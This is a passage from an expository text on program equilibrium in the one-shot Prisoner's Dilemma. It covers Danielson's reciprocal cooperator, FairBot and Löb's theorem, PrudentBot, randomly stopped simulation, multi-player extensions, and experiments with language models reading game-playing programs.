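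The reciprocal cooperator avoids these loops because it never runs an opponent against itself, but this also lets a cheat exploit it. Suppose an opponent cooperates with the exact text of Cu and defects against every other program. It passes both parts of the test, so the reciprocal cooperator plays C, and the cheat defects and gets 3. A third step, in which the reciprocal cooperator runs the opponent against itself and defects if the opponent does, would catch the cheat. But the reciprocal cooperator would then never finish against the conditional cooperator, because each would be running the other.

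The conditional cooperator can't be cheated in this way, because it copies the move its opponent will actually make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a player seems guaranteed at least the payoff for mutual defection whenever it is coherently paired. The reciprocal cooperator finishes against more opponents but, unlike the conditional cooperator, is not always safe when it finishes.

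### The "moral monster"

Gauthier objected that the reciprocal cooperator, when it works as Danielson intended, exploits unconditional cooperators. In Philipps's comparison, a conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price, while a reciprocally cooperative one does so only if the customer bargains for it. Danielson thought that Gauthier's conditional cooperator was passing up a gain for no reason, since an unconditional cooperator will cooperate whatever happens. Gauthier replied that a player who exploits such people is a "moral monster".

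Philipps shows how Gauthier's rule is related to Danielson's by writing rules as strings of moves and combining parts of different strings. Gauthier's rule plays C, C, D, D against Cu, I, O and Du respectively. A bully, who is tough with soft players and gives in to tough ones, plays D, D, C, C. Taking the first move from the bully and the other three from Gauthier's rule gives D, C, D, D, which is Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. It defects against unconditional cooperators, as the bully does, and treats everyone else as Gauthier's player does.

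MIRROR and the kin-recognisers also defect against unconditional cooperators, but they defect against every program they don't recognise. The reciprocal cooperator defects because it has established that its opponent would cooperate regardless, so the charge of exploitation fits it better.

According to Philipps, Danielson defended the reciprocal cooperator on Gauthier's own ground, rather than answering that morality is irrelevant to rational players. He asked what a society of each kind would be like. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, whom defectors live off, so they indirectly help defectors survive. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both defectors and unconditional cooperators.

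We can check this with the payoffs in the table. Suppose five unconditional cooperators and two defectors share a tournament with three conditional players of one kind or the other.

| | With three conditional cooperators | With three reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| **Each unconditional cooperator** | 14 | 8 |
| **Each defector** | 19 | 19 |
| **Each conditional or reciprocal cooperator** | 16 | 21 |

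The defectors come first in one tournament and second in the other. They score 19 in both, so the reciprocal cooperators don't hurt them directly. The reciprocal cooperators overtake the defectors by exploiting the same victims and making those victims disappear sooner.

Danielson's argument is stronger when there are no defectors at the start. Conditional and unconditional cooperators then all get 2 in every match, and nothing limits the number of unconditional cooperators. Once there are at least as many unconditional cooperators as conditional ones, a single new defector will outscore everyone. Reciprocal cooperators would have kept the unconditional cooperators from becoming so common.

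However, reciprocal cooperators have an advantage only while there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. Once those are gone, conditional and reciprocal cooperators get the same payoffs from each other and from defectors. Conditional cooperators could then become common by chance, and unconditional cooperators could survive among them again. Danielson's player is also not the only one that can succeed in evolution. Danielson (2002) later noted in *Competition among cooperators* that, in an account by Sethi and Somanathan, a wide variety of reciprocal strategies survive evolutionary pressure.

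Philipps rejects the moral conclusion. He compares the argument to Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. Applied to people, this would mean getting rid of the careless to deprive profiteers of their income. Philipps thinks a state that did this would give up any claim to be moral. He also compares the argument to Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, in which usurers benefit society by forcing everyone else to look after themselves.

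This is a fair objection to using the tournament as a test of morality, since a score shows only who survives. It doesn't show that Danielson was wrong about which players survive. To challenge that claim, Philipps argues separately that readiness to exploit may not be rational either. If merchants charge a fair price only to those who bargain, everyone has to spend time bargaining. Philipps cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, where customers could rely on getting the lowest feasible price without haggling. The practice was very profitable, although Weber traced it to religious and moral motives. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma deduct nothing for bargaining or for having to check every partner, so Danielson's tournament could not have revealed this advantage.

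Other players might also punish the reciprocal cooperator. Philipps describes a rule at the next level that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. It is one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules at that level, each of which gives a move against each of the sixteen rules below. A player following it would cooperate with defectors and get 0 from them, so it could not survive alone. Philipps suggests that a rule that suppresses only one kind of player would need support from other rules, in a kind of division of labor.

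## Proof search and randomly stopped simulation

When a conditional cooperator meets a copy of itself with one extra space, neither program ever moves. To avoid this, the program can search for a proof that an unfamiliar opponent will cooperate, or it can simulate the opponent and stop at a random point. Either way, its cooperation still depends on what the opponent does rather than on the exact text of the opponent's code.

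### Cooperating when there is a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which plays C if it can prove that its opponent will play C against it, and otherwise plays D. Its proofs start from the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Every program text has a Gödel number, so "this program plays C against that one" can be written as a statement about numbers, and FairBot can search for a proof of it without running either program.

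If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft using a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. This result is not obvious, because both programs would defect if there were no proofs to find. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes what looks like an infinite regress, in which each program waits to prove something about the other.

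*Löb's theorem* is the result that Peano Arithmetic can prove a statement P whenever it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P, even though a proof is supposed to establish that something is true. Let P be "0 = 1". Peano Arithmetic can prove that 0 is not 1, so if it could also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. That would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says a consistent theory of this kind can't do. Löb's theorem extends this result to other statements by showing that Peano Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P.

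The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that mentions itself, which logicians can construct in much the same way that Howard made a program test for its own text:

L: "If L is provable, then P."

Suppose that Peano Arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P". It can then reason as follows.

1. If L has a proof, then "if L is provable, then P" has a proof, because that is what L says. "L is provable" also has a proof, which consists of checking the proof of L. Putting these together gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
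2. If P is provable, then P is true, by assumption. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 is the sentence L, so L now has a proof.
4. Since L is provable, P follows by step 2.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose that Row and Column each submit a FairBot, but their designers wrote the two texts differently. Let A stand for "Row's program cooperates with Column's" and B for "Column's program cooperates with Row's". Anyone who reads the texts can prove two things:

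If B is provable, then A. If A is provable, then B.

Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation from these two statements.

1. If A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each search therefore finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and both programs play C. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that either program cooperates.

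Gauthier's constrained maximizers follow the conditions "*a* if and only if *b*" and "*b* if and only if *a*", which are true whether both cooperate or both defect. FairBot replaces "*b*" with "*b* is provable", which rules out mutual defection. If two FairBots both defected, there would be no proof that either cooperates, but the argument above is such a proof.

The argument uses only what each program does when it finds a proof, so the programs can differ in spacing, programming language or even axioms. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot whose axioms include "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" cooperates with one whose axioms include "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", because the proof needs only principles that they share.

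### Limiting the length of the proofs

As described so far, FairBot may never choose a move, because its search through all possible proofs never ends if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. The halting problem means that no program can always tell when this will happen. A working FairBot checks every proof up to a fixed length and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough. The limits don't have to be equal, as Filan (2026) notes in a conversation with the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

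This is surprising, because J. V. Howard's simulators with different limits defected against each other. But a proof, unlike a simulation, can be much shorter than the computation it is about. To prove that Column's FairBot cooperates, Row's program only has to prove that Column's search will succeed, without going through the candidates one at a time.

### Exactly one outcome for each pair

FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a *modal agent*. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. A game between any two modal agents has exactly one outcome. Barasz and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, who looked for fixed points of programs that respond to each other's moves and in many cases found several or none.

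The reason is easiest to see in how logicians evaluate statements about provability. They use levels numbered from 0, and count a statement as provable at one level if it is true at every lower level. Nothing lies below level 0, so every statement counts as provable there. A modal agent's move at any level depends only on what is provable at that level, and so only on the moves at lower levels. One can therefore work out the moves from level 0 upward, with exactly one possible move for each program at each level. After some level the moves stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the programs make.

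The next table does this for two pairs. The opposite-player in the last column plays D if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and C otherwise. FairBot's move is listed first.

| Level | Two FairBots | FairBot and opposite-player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CC | CD |
| 1 | CC | DD |
| 2 | CC | DC |
| 3 and above | CC | DC |

When an imitator and an opposite-player simulated each other with a fixed number of levels, their moves kept changing as the limit rose, because each move depended only on the move one level below. With proof search, a single failure at a low level rules out a proof at every higher level. The opposite-player defects at level 0, so its cooperation is not provable at any higher level, and FairBot never goes back to cooperating.

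Unlike the levels in Nigel Howard's metagames, these levels are part of the calculation and each includes both players, so a player can meet a copy of itself.

### What happens to the contradictory pair

We can check the table's last column without using levels. Suppose that FairBot cooperated with the opposite-player. It would have found a proof that the opposite-player cooperates, so the opposite-player would cooperate. But repeating FairBot's search up to the point where it succeeds would prove that FairBot cooperates, and the opposite-player's rule would then require it to defect, which is a contradiction. So FairBot defects. Since the statement that FairBot cooperates is false, it has no proof, and the opposite-player cooperates.

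FairBot gets 3 and the opposite-player gets 0. We showed that the opposite-player cooperates, but FairBot can't, because our argument assumed that the axioms prove only true statements. To prove that the opposite-player cooperates, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that some statement has no proof. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so this would amount to proving its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. Barasz and colleagues note the same obstacle in a simpler case. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that an unconditional defector's cooperation is unprovable unless we add the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

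FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. An opponent can cooperate even when no such proof exists, in which case FairBot defects. The two moves then differ, but this is not a contradiction, because both programs have followed their rules.

### Which move needs the proof

The same difference means there is more than one way to turn "I will if you will, and I won't if you won't" into a search for proofs, and the resulting programs behave very differently. FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, while another program could cooperate unless it can prove that its opponent defects.

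| | Column needs a proof to cooperate | Column needs a proof to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row needs a proof to cooperate** | CC | DC |
| **Row needs a proof to defect** | CD | DD |

Two programs that each defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. Oesterheld explains to Filan that FairBot's reasoning doesn't depend on cooperation being better than defection. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the argument that two FairBots cooperate therefore gives a proof of mutual defection.

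The outcome of a match between the two kinds of program was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* solved it for one particular set of axioms and rules of proof, with the same limit on both searches. Exchanging the names of the two moves turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The result is the same match with the players' positions exchanged and both moves reversed, so the two programs must make different moves. Because FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

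A designer choosing between these two programs would prefer FairBot whatever the other designer chose. FairBot gets 2 instead of 0 against another FairBot, and 3 instead of 1 against the program that needs a proof to defect. Two such designers would both choose FairBot and get 2 each.

FairBot is also a best reply to itself when the designers can choose any program. It cooperates only with opponents that cooperate, so no opponent can get more than 2 against it. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium.

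### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste of a point. They propose PrudentBot, which has a purpose similar to that of Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates if it can prove two things:

1. The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. The opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators, which fail the second test. The first test is about the opponent's move in the actual match, so an opponent that cooperates only with stand-ins can't exploit PrudentBot.

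For the second test, PrudentBot may use the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic alone can't prove that no such proof exists. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot would defect even against copies of itself.

The stand-in is also necessary. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how opponents play against itself cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against unconditional cooperators. If the agent cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, and so does an unconditional cooperator, so the agent has no way to tell them apart.

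Barasz and colleagues respond to the charge that it is wrong to exploit those who trust blindly by describing a person with a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse but "cooperated" by staying mild, and the person could return the favor by going out and infecting friends. Nobody thinks the virus deserves this. The example shows that some things that fit the description of an unconditional cooperator have no claim to our cooperation, but it doesn't show that a trusting person has none, which was Gauthier's concern.

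### Simulating with a random end

Running a program takes no understanding of it, whereas proofs about a long or obscure program may be very hard to find. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that runs its opponent and still finishes. With some small probability *e*, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the resulting move. Oesterheld calls it the ε-grounded Fair Bot, and we can call it a *grounded imitator*.

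Suppose two grounded imitators meet. Row's program may simulate Column's, which may simulate Row's, and so on. Each new run has a chance *e* of cooperating outright, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move, so Row cooperates. Column cooperates for the same reason, though his chain usually has a different length.

Let N be the average number of runs in a chain, including the first. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − *e* it starts another chain of the same kind. So

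N = 1 + (1 − *e*)N, which gives N = 1/*e*.

With *e* = 0.1, a chain has ten runs on average, and about one chain in 200 has more than fifty.

Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat because it also starts by cooperating and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. Here the rounds are simulations, and the programs play the real game only once.

### How large the chance can be

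A larger *e* saves time but gives more away to defectors. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. A player's expected payoff is therefore 1, plus twice the probability that the other cooperates, minus the probability that she does. Suppose that Column submits a grounded imitator, and Row submits any program that finishes against it and cooperates with probability *p*. Column's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, so Row expects

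1 + 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] − *p* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

If *e* is below ½, this increases with *p*, so Row does best to cooperate for certain, which gives her 2. Another grounded imitator does this, so two grounded imitators form a program equilibrium. If *e* is above ½, Row does best to defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which cooperation gives the other player 3. With these payoffs, *e* can be as high as ⅔.

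The next table shows what different values of *e* cost.

| *e* | Average runs in a chain | Defector's payoff | Grounded imitator's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

The formula also shows why a designer can't gain by tampering with the end of the chain. With a fixed, even number of simulations, Row gained a point by making her program defect there. Suppose she now changes her grounded imitator so that, the one time in ten it moves without simulating, it defects instead of cooperating. Some chains then end in her defection and others in Column's cooperation. Her program cooperates with probability 0.47, and her expected payoff falls from 2 to about 1.58.

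The simulation ends even if only one of the two programs can stop at random. Suppose Column submits the simple imitator, which always runs its opponent, and Row's program has *e* = 0.1. Every chain still ends in Row's cooperation, but the chains are about twice as long because only every second run can end them.

### The contradictory pair with a random end

A random end also gives a definite result when an imitator meets an opposite-player. Suppose that each cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs the other, with the imitator copying the result and the opposite-player reversing it. Let *x* be the probability that the imitator cooperates and *y* the probability that the opposite-player does. Then

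*x* = 0.1 + 0.9*y* and *y* = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − *x*).

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.55 and *y* ≈ 0.50. The imitator expects a payoff of about 1.45 and the opposite-player about 1.60. As *e* gets smaller, both probabilities approach ½ and both payoffs approach 1.5, the payoff the players got when Bastianello and Ismail settled the disagreement by averaging.

Proof search resolves the contradiction with one fixed outcome that favors FairBot, while randomly stopped simulation resolves it with a nearly even lottery. Under random stopping, the imitator matches its opponent's move only about half the time, because it copies a move the opponent made in a simulation, and the opponent may move differently in the real game.

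### Programs of different kinds

Oesterheld's note proves that proof search and random stopping are compatible, which matters because both would be of limited use if every player had to choose the same one. Suppose FairBot meets a grounded imitator, and let G stand for "the grounded imitator is certain to cooperate".

1. If G is provable, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then G is true, because the imitator either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation.
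3. So if G is provable, G is true, and by Löb's theorem G is provable.

Both programs therefore cooperate. Oesterheld gets the same result for a program by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell that searches for a proof of a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove against an exact copy because the two halves of the statement are equivalent.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment, because a grounded imitator sometimes cooperates with a defector and so fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld's version only requires proof that the opponent defects against a defector with at least a certain probability. With *e* = 0.1, the grounded imitator passes if the required probability is 90 per cent or less. Any two of these four kinds of program then cooperate and are best replies to each other. When MIRROR meets any of the four, neither program cooperates.

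### More than two players

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. If it simulates both whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, each run starts 2(1 − *e*) new ones on average. With *e* = 0.1 this is 1.8, so the tenth generation of simulations has more than 350 runs on average, and the process may never end.

A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but Cooper and colleagues give a game in which this isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can cooperate, or punish player 2 or 3 by taking 3 from him and giving it to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, he gets 11. Punishment by player 1 reduces this to 8, which is still more than 6. To deter player 2, player 3 must defect as well, which leaves player 2 with 5.

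Suppose that player 1's program simulates only player 2 and finds that he defects. Player 2 may have defected to gain 5 points or to punish player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation, so player 1 doesn't know which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below *e*. If there are none, it moves at once. If there are four, it acts as if four rounds had already happened, and simulates everyone's moves in those rounds. It gives each simulated program the list with numbers removed from the start, so that the simulated program counts fewer earlier rounds. The count falls with every further simulation, so the process ends, and player 1 can see who defected first. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, just as players in a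 repeated game may not know which round is the last.

If these programs share a list of random numbers, they can support any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than her threat point. This is close to Tennenholtz's folk theorem but doesn't require identical texts. If each program has only its own random numbers, the results are weaker. Cooper and colleagues still get more equilibria than Oesterheld's original program does, even with two players. They also get a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's moves, as in their three-player example and our Prisoner's Dilemma. But they prove that, in general, simulation-based programs can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers. Exactly which outcomes they can support is an open question.

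The amount of computation also grows quickly. If three players' programs carry out these instructions literally, a program with *T* earlier rounds to consider causes 4ᵀ runs, counting its own. With *e* = 0.1, the average number of earlier rounds is nine, and a program with nine earlier rounds causes 4⁹ = 262,144 runs. Most of these repeat one another, so a computer that stored the results would need only 28 runs.

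### Comparison with matching

The table compares MIRROR with the two new methods in the tournaments where each of ten programs plays every other program once. It assumes that FairBot's limit on proofs is large enough.

| | MIRROR | FairBot | Grounded imitator, *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five copies and five defectors** | copies 13, defectors 9 | copies 13, defectors 9 | copies 12.5, defectors 10 |
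| **Two dialects, five programs of each** | 13 each | 18 each | 18 each |
| **An unconditional cooperator's payoff against it** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Work in each match** | one reading of the opponent's text | a search through all proofs up to the limit | about ten runs against its own kind |

FairBot and the grounded imitator cooperate across dialects, so no one loses five points because of extra spaces anymore. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because neither program correctly classifies every opponent. FairBot defects against some cooperators, such as the proof-based opposite-player, because it can't find a proof that they cooperate. The grounded imitator only repeats what its opponent did in one simulation, without classifying the opponent.

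FairBot's search takes by far the most computation, since trying every possible text would take impossibly long even for a short proof. Barasz and colleagues accept that the computations might be intractable and say that their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible. A cleverer search could find some proofs quickly, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. A grounded imitator could run the network instead. The online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects that this can also be slow, since every run in the chain takes as long as the opponent does.

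A defector can't exploit MIRROR or FairBot, but gains 0.2 from a grounded imitator. The grounded imitator may also fail to finish. If its opponent runs forever, it moves only in the one match in ten when it cooperates without running the opponent. MIRROR doesn't run the opponent, and FairBot stops at its limit, so both always move. Cooper and colleagues restrict the programs that players may submit, so that no player can gain by submitting one that never halts.

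Looser matching takes little computation but is easier to cheat. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' text. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Language models that read programs

A language model can also judge a program by reading it, without a formal proof or a full simulation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84.2 per cent with nearly every meaningful name replaced by a random string. In a second experiment, pairs of agents built on the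 model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten-round games, and rewrote them after seeing each other's previous program. The agents were told to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception, or to deceive where it helped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. The first programs examined the opponent's text most, and later ones relied mainly on the opponent's earlier moves. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a language model repeatedly revise a program in response to its opponent's text, using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code ran. They report that this solved several coordination games and a task in which players gather food together on a grid. These models are no longer the strongest, so the accuracy figures may understate what language models can now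 do. But an error rate of 12 per cent would matter to a player who cooperates because of a prediction, since FairBot's safety depends on never accepting a false proof. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments also used repeated games, in which Tit for Tat can sustain cooperation without reading any program, so they don't show whether language models could cooperate this way in a single game.
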